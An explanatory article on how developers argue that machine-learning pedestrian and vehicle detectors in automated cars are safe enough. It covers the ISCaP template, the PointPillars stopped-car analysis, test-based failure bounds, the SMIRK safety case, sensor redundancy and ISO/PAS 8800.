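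Researchers trained a network on JAAD and measured its *log-average miss rate*, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over a range of false-alarm rates. The rate was 7.96 per cent for fully visible pedestrians between 100 and 200 pixels tall, and 46.78 per cent for those between 50 and 75 pixels. An adult at 50 metres, the distance where the car has to decide, is 54 pixels tall, so the network would miss almost half of the pedestrians there. The researchers could not test the limit of one missed frame in five because they did not have the rest of the car's processing software.

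People can check these requirements, unlike a formula over pixels. A reviewer can look for umbrellas in a set of videos without knowing how a network recognises a person. But several requirements call for a "sufficient range" without giving a figure, and the check found only gaps that somebody had thought to look for.

### The ISCaP template

The crossing study does not relate its tolerances to a number of crashes. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) proposes a template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), that connects the car's crash rate to error rates developers can measure on test images. Each step between the two is a calculation, so only the claims at the bottom of the argument rely on generalising from data.

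1. The top claim sets an upper bound on the probability that, in a randomly chosen frame, the car is in a crash caused by misperception. It assumes that every other component works as designed.
2. Engineers divide these crashes into *hazardous misperception patterns*. Each pattern combines a driving scenario with the sequences of misperceptions that would cause a crash in it. For example, a car is waiting to turn left, and the detector misses an oncoming vehicle for several frames.
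3. For each pattern, they multiply three rates: how often the scenario occurs, how often one of the sequences occurs in that scenario, and how often the sequence then leads to a crash. They also have to show that the scenario cannot end in such a crash without one of the sequences.
4. They split the second rate by conditions that affect perception but not the way the car drives, such as poor light or a crowded street.
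5. A *linking expression* converts the rate of errors in single frames into the rate of dangerous sequences.
6. Tests on labelled data provide the rate for single frames, plus a margin for sampling error.

Written as a formula, steps 2 and 3 are

crash bound = residual + sum over all patterns of (scenario rate × sequence rate × crash rate).

The residual covers crashes that fit none of the patterns. Salay and colleagues suggest taking it from accident statistics. One American classification of the situations that lead to crashes covers 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves a residual of 0.6 per cent. Using this figure assumes that automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers, although a network may make mistakes that no person would.

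Each test counts only the misperceptions that matter for its pattern. If the pattern is about the vehicle ahead, the test does not count a car that the detector misses in a side street. When developers retrain the detector, they have to measure the single-frame rates again but can keep the test data and the structure of the argument.

### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues apply the template to PointPillars, a network that finds objects in laser scans. The car drives at up to 40 km/h under the conditions in KITTI, a public dataset recorded in Germany by day and in clear summer weather. The researchers analyse one pattern, in which the car approaches a stopped vehicle and interrupts its braking because the detector misses that vehicle.

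Comfortable braking from top speed takes up to 55 frames, at 10 frames a second. The researchers found from calculations and simulations that the shortest dangerous interruption is 0.48 seconds, or five frames. A tracking program also keeps the stopped car in memory until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so it takes at least 14 missed frames to cause a crash.

In the terms used for the brake program, "the detector misses the car in at most 13 of the 55 frames" is a sufficient precondition for stopping in time, provided the model of the car is right. It is not the weakest, because some sequences with more misses are harmless. For example, the car can still stop after two separate groups of nine misses. The researchers cautiously count every sequence with 14 or more misses as a crash.

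They divided the test data into ordinary scenes and crowded ones, with more than 10 objects within 40 metres:

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Car ahead missed | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| With margin for sampling error | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| At least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Share of scenes (upper limit) | 97.3% | 4.3% |

The fourth row follows from the third by the binomial formula, which assumes that a miss in one frame does not make a miss in the next more likely. The two results, weighted by the shares in the last row, add up to about 1 × 10⁻⁴ for each approach to a stopped car. The researchers assume one such approach every 500 metres, which gives a final bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame.

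This bound allows one crash in about 10,000 approaches, or one every 5,000 kilometres. The true rate may be much lower because several of the assumptions are cautious, but the bound is too high to show that the car is safe, and it covers only one pattern. Salay and colleagues leave the residual open and call the analysis partial.

The breakdown also shows that more testing would help in crowded scenes, which contribute almost 90 per cent of the bound. The detector missed a smaller share of cars in these scenes, but their contribution is large because only 67 frames were tested. If 1,479 crowded frames had given the same miss rate, the final bound would be about a ninth as high. However, the 4.5 per cent miss rate represents only three misses, too few for the normal approximation that the researchers use for the margin. An exact binomial interval at the same confidence level has an upper limit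 of about 15 per cent instead of 11, which raises the final bound more than tenfold.

Salay and colleagues themselves consider the assumption of independence appropriate for typical cars but doubt it for unusual ones. They expect that if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss it in every later frame. If one stopped car in 1,000 were of this kind, these cars alone would cause a dangerous sequence in one approach out of 1,000, ten times the rate calculated for all cars together.

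### What a test without failures proves

Developers can avoid the assumption about frames by counting failures in whole approaches, but then they need many more tests. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no failures occur, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which this probability is 5 per cent. Any higher failure rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95 per cent of such sets of n trials.

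For small p, the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A test of 300 trials without a failure therefore shows a failure rate below 1 per cent, and showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million trials. If a single trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and developers need about 4.7 million trials to show the same one-in-a-million rate. To confirm the rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴ for the stopped car directly, they would need 30,000 approaches without a dangerous sequence, or 15,000 kilometres of driving with one approach every 500 metres.

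A camera recording 10 frames a second collects three million frames in 83 hours. But consecutive frames are almost identical, so their errors are not independent, as with the vote over three frames. Suppose each pedestrian is in view for five seconds, so the three million frames show 60,000 people. If the detector finds each person either in every frame or in none, the test has only 60,000 independent trials. The bound is then one missed pedestrian in 20,000, not one in a million.

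Pedestrians who walk down the same street on the same afternoon are not fully independent either. Engineers can count encounters instead of frames and spread them over many places and days, but they still have to judge how many independent trials the data amount to. *Assessing the Safety of Environment Perception in Automated Driving Vehicles* (2020) summarises statistical methods for estimating sensor reliability from data collected in field tests and on proving grounds.

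The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. Suppose three million independent trials produced no failures, and 1 per cent of them took place in fog. The bound for all conditions together is one in a million, but for fog alone, with only 30,000 trials, it is one in 10,000. If the car moves to a city with fog on a third of all days, the overall bound no longer applies. For a type of vehicle introduced after the test, there are no trials and therefore no bound. Strictly speaking, retraining also invalidates the bound, because the new network is a different function.

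### Images that the dataset lacks

A labelled dataset defines the correct output only for its own images, so one can object that it is not a specification and that requirements on a dataset only describe a collection of files.

This is true of a dataset on its own, but the requirement in the crossing study is about the scene. The detector must place each pedestrian near the crossing within 50 centimetres of their actual position, including in images nobody has collected. The test images are a sample for estimating how often the detector violates this requirement, just as a poll of some voters is used to estimate the views of all voters. If the sample is random, the 3/n bound covers the uncollected images too.

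The sample is the weak point of this reply, because nobody can draw images at random from future traffic. Developers choose the routes and days for collecting data, and they use data requirements to correct for those choices. They can also compare the dataset with independent figures, and Salay and colleagues suggest weather records for rain and visibility and sales statistics for vehicle colours and shapes. Neither the requirements nor the comparisons help with objects that nobody has thought of.

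Even a perfect sample gives only a rate. Unlike a weakest precondition, the rate does not identify the images in which the detector will miss a pedestrian.

### The SMIRK safety case

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They have published the software and a complete safety case of this type. They followed AMLAS, a six-stage method from the University of York that produces 34 pieces of evidence, such as requirements, datasets and test logs.

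The safety case became large even though the ODD is deliberately tiny. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still, or walks or runs in a straight line at a constant speed.

Several requirements come from the crossing study, with changes. The detector must have an accuracy of 93 per cent for pedestrians within 80 metres, and in 99 per cent of sequences of five images it must miss a pedestrian no more than once. A detector that missed 7 per cent of images independently could meet the first requirement but fail the second, because it would stay within one miss in only 95.8 per cent of sequences. The limit of 50 centimetres is unchanged, although the car, the road and the required action are different.

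Borg and colleagues also replaced "sufficient" in the data requirements. Their images must include the complete range of environmental factors in the ODD and all types of pedestrians. They can require all types of pedestrians because the simulator's catalogue contains only eight suitable figures, whereas no such catalogue exists for real roads. Each figure appears in 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, for a total of 4,928.

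When the researchers split their development data into training and validation sets, they kept frames from the same video together so that almost identical images wouldn't appear in both. They also used different human figures for development, internal testing and final verification. The child and the construction worker appear only in the verification data, so the final test includes people unlike those in the training images. But it includes only three figures, however many frames the simulator produces.

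### Monitors and redundant sensors

SMIRK uses a second sensor and a monitor. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to the pedestrian detector. If the detector finds a pedestrian, an *anomaly detector* checks whether the image resembles the training data. Ordinary code then applies simple rules, for example that pedestrians do not fly. The car brakes only if all these checks pass.

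This design makes needless braking less likely but misses more pedestrians. Suppose the radar misses 1 per cent of pedestrians and the camera's detector independently misses 7 per cent. If both must detect a pedestrian before the car brakes, the system misses 7.9 per cent. If either is enough, it misses only 0.07 per cent, but a false alarm from either makes the car brake. The anomaly detector has a similar effect. If the pedestrian detector correctly finds someone in an unusual costume but the anomaly detector rejects the image, the car does not brake.

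Borg and colleagues justify this choice by arguing that SMIRK only assists a driver, who can still brake if the system misses a pedestrian but can do nothing about a sudden unnecessary stop. In a driverless car, nobody is there to brake after a miss, so a rejected image would have to lead to a cautious action such as slowing down. A monitor that is good evidence in one safety case can therefore be useless in another.

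Redundancy can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. If two sensors fail independently, each in one encounter out of 1,000, both fail together in one encounter out of a million. Showing the rate for each sensor takes only about 3,000 encounters without a failure. This reduction depends entirely on independence. If heavy rain blinds both sensors in one encounter out of 10,000, they fail together at least 100 times as often as calculated, and a test of 3,000 encounters would probably not include a single case. Developers therefore need separate evidence about common causes of failure.

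When a system has several sensors, engineers also need to decide how good each one has to be. *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) derives quantitative requirements for perception from the safety requirements of the whole system. (SOTIF, "safety of the intended functionality", is the subject of ISO 21448.) The paper uses a model of collision severity to limit errors in an object's estimated state, and a Bayesian model to limit uncertainty about whether the object exists. It divides the requirements among components using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that gives each participant a share based on its average contribution to the result.

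### Apollo on a Dutch motorway

SMIRK's developers designed the system and its safety case together. *Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022) instead assesses existing software, the perception system of the open-source driving platform Apollo 7.0, for use on a 3.4-kilometre stretch of the A270 in the Netherlands. The researchers described this stretch as the ODD, analysed the hazards and derived 58 safety requirements.

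Apollo met 38 of the requirements at design level but failed most of those specific to machine learning. The researchers assessed the design and did not measure how well the system drives, so a failed requirement is a gap in the safety case and does not prove that the car would crash. The result suggests that this software was hard to assess mainly because of its trained parts, even on a short stretch of a single road.

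### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI, mainly machine learning. According to its introduction, detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk are not possible because the applications vary widely and the technology is changing quickly. ISO does not give the lack of a formula for pedestrians as a reason.

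The document focuses instead on principles for an *assurance argument*, in effect a safety case for the AI components, which each project has to construct for itself. Its clauses cover the same substitutes that the crossing study and SMIRK use:

- Developers derive safety requirements for the AI system, refine the definition of its input space, and choose metrics and thresholds.
- They analyse the safety of the datasets, and specify, verify, validate and maintain them.
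- They test the component and the whole AI system, with both virtual and physical tests.
- They plan measures for operation, collect data from the field, re-evaluate the argument periodically, and approve the system again after retraining.

One clause discusses the role of quantitative targets alongside qualitative arguments. An annex covers identifying software units in neural-network systems, a question that participants in the Swedish workshops had left open. The document does not include hazard analysis, which remains part of the safety work on the whole vehicle.

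ISO lists the 2024 edition of ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision. When that edition appeared, ISO/TS 5083, a document on automated driving systems, was in preparation, with an annex that applies the edition's guidance to such systems. In June 2026, work began on a document that DIN, the German standards body, lists as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. It is planned as a technical report, ISO/AWI TR 25016, and so will provide information without setting requirements.
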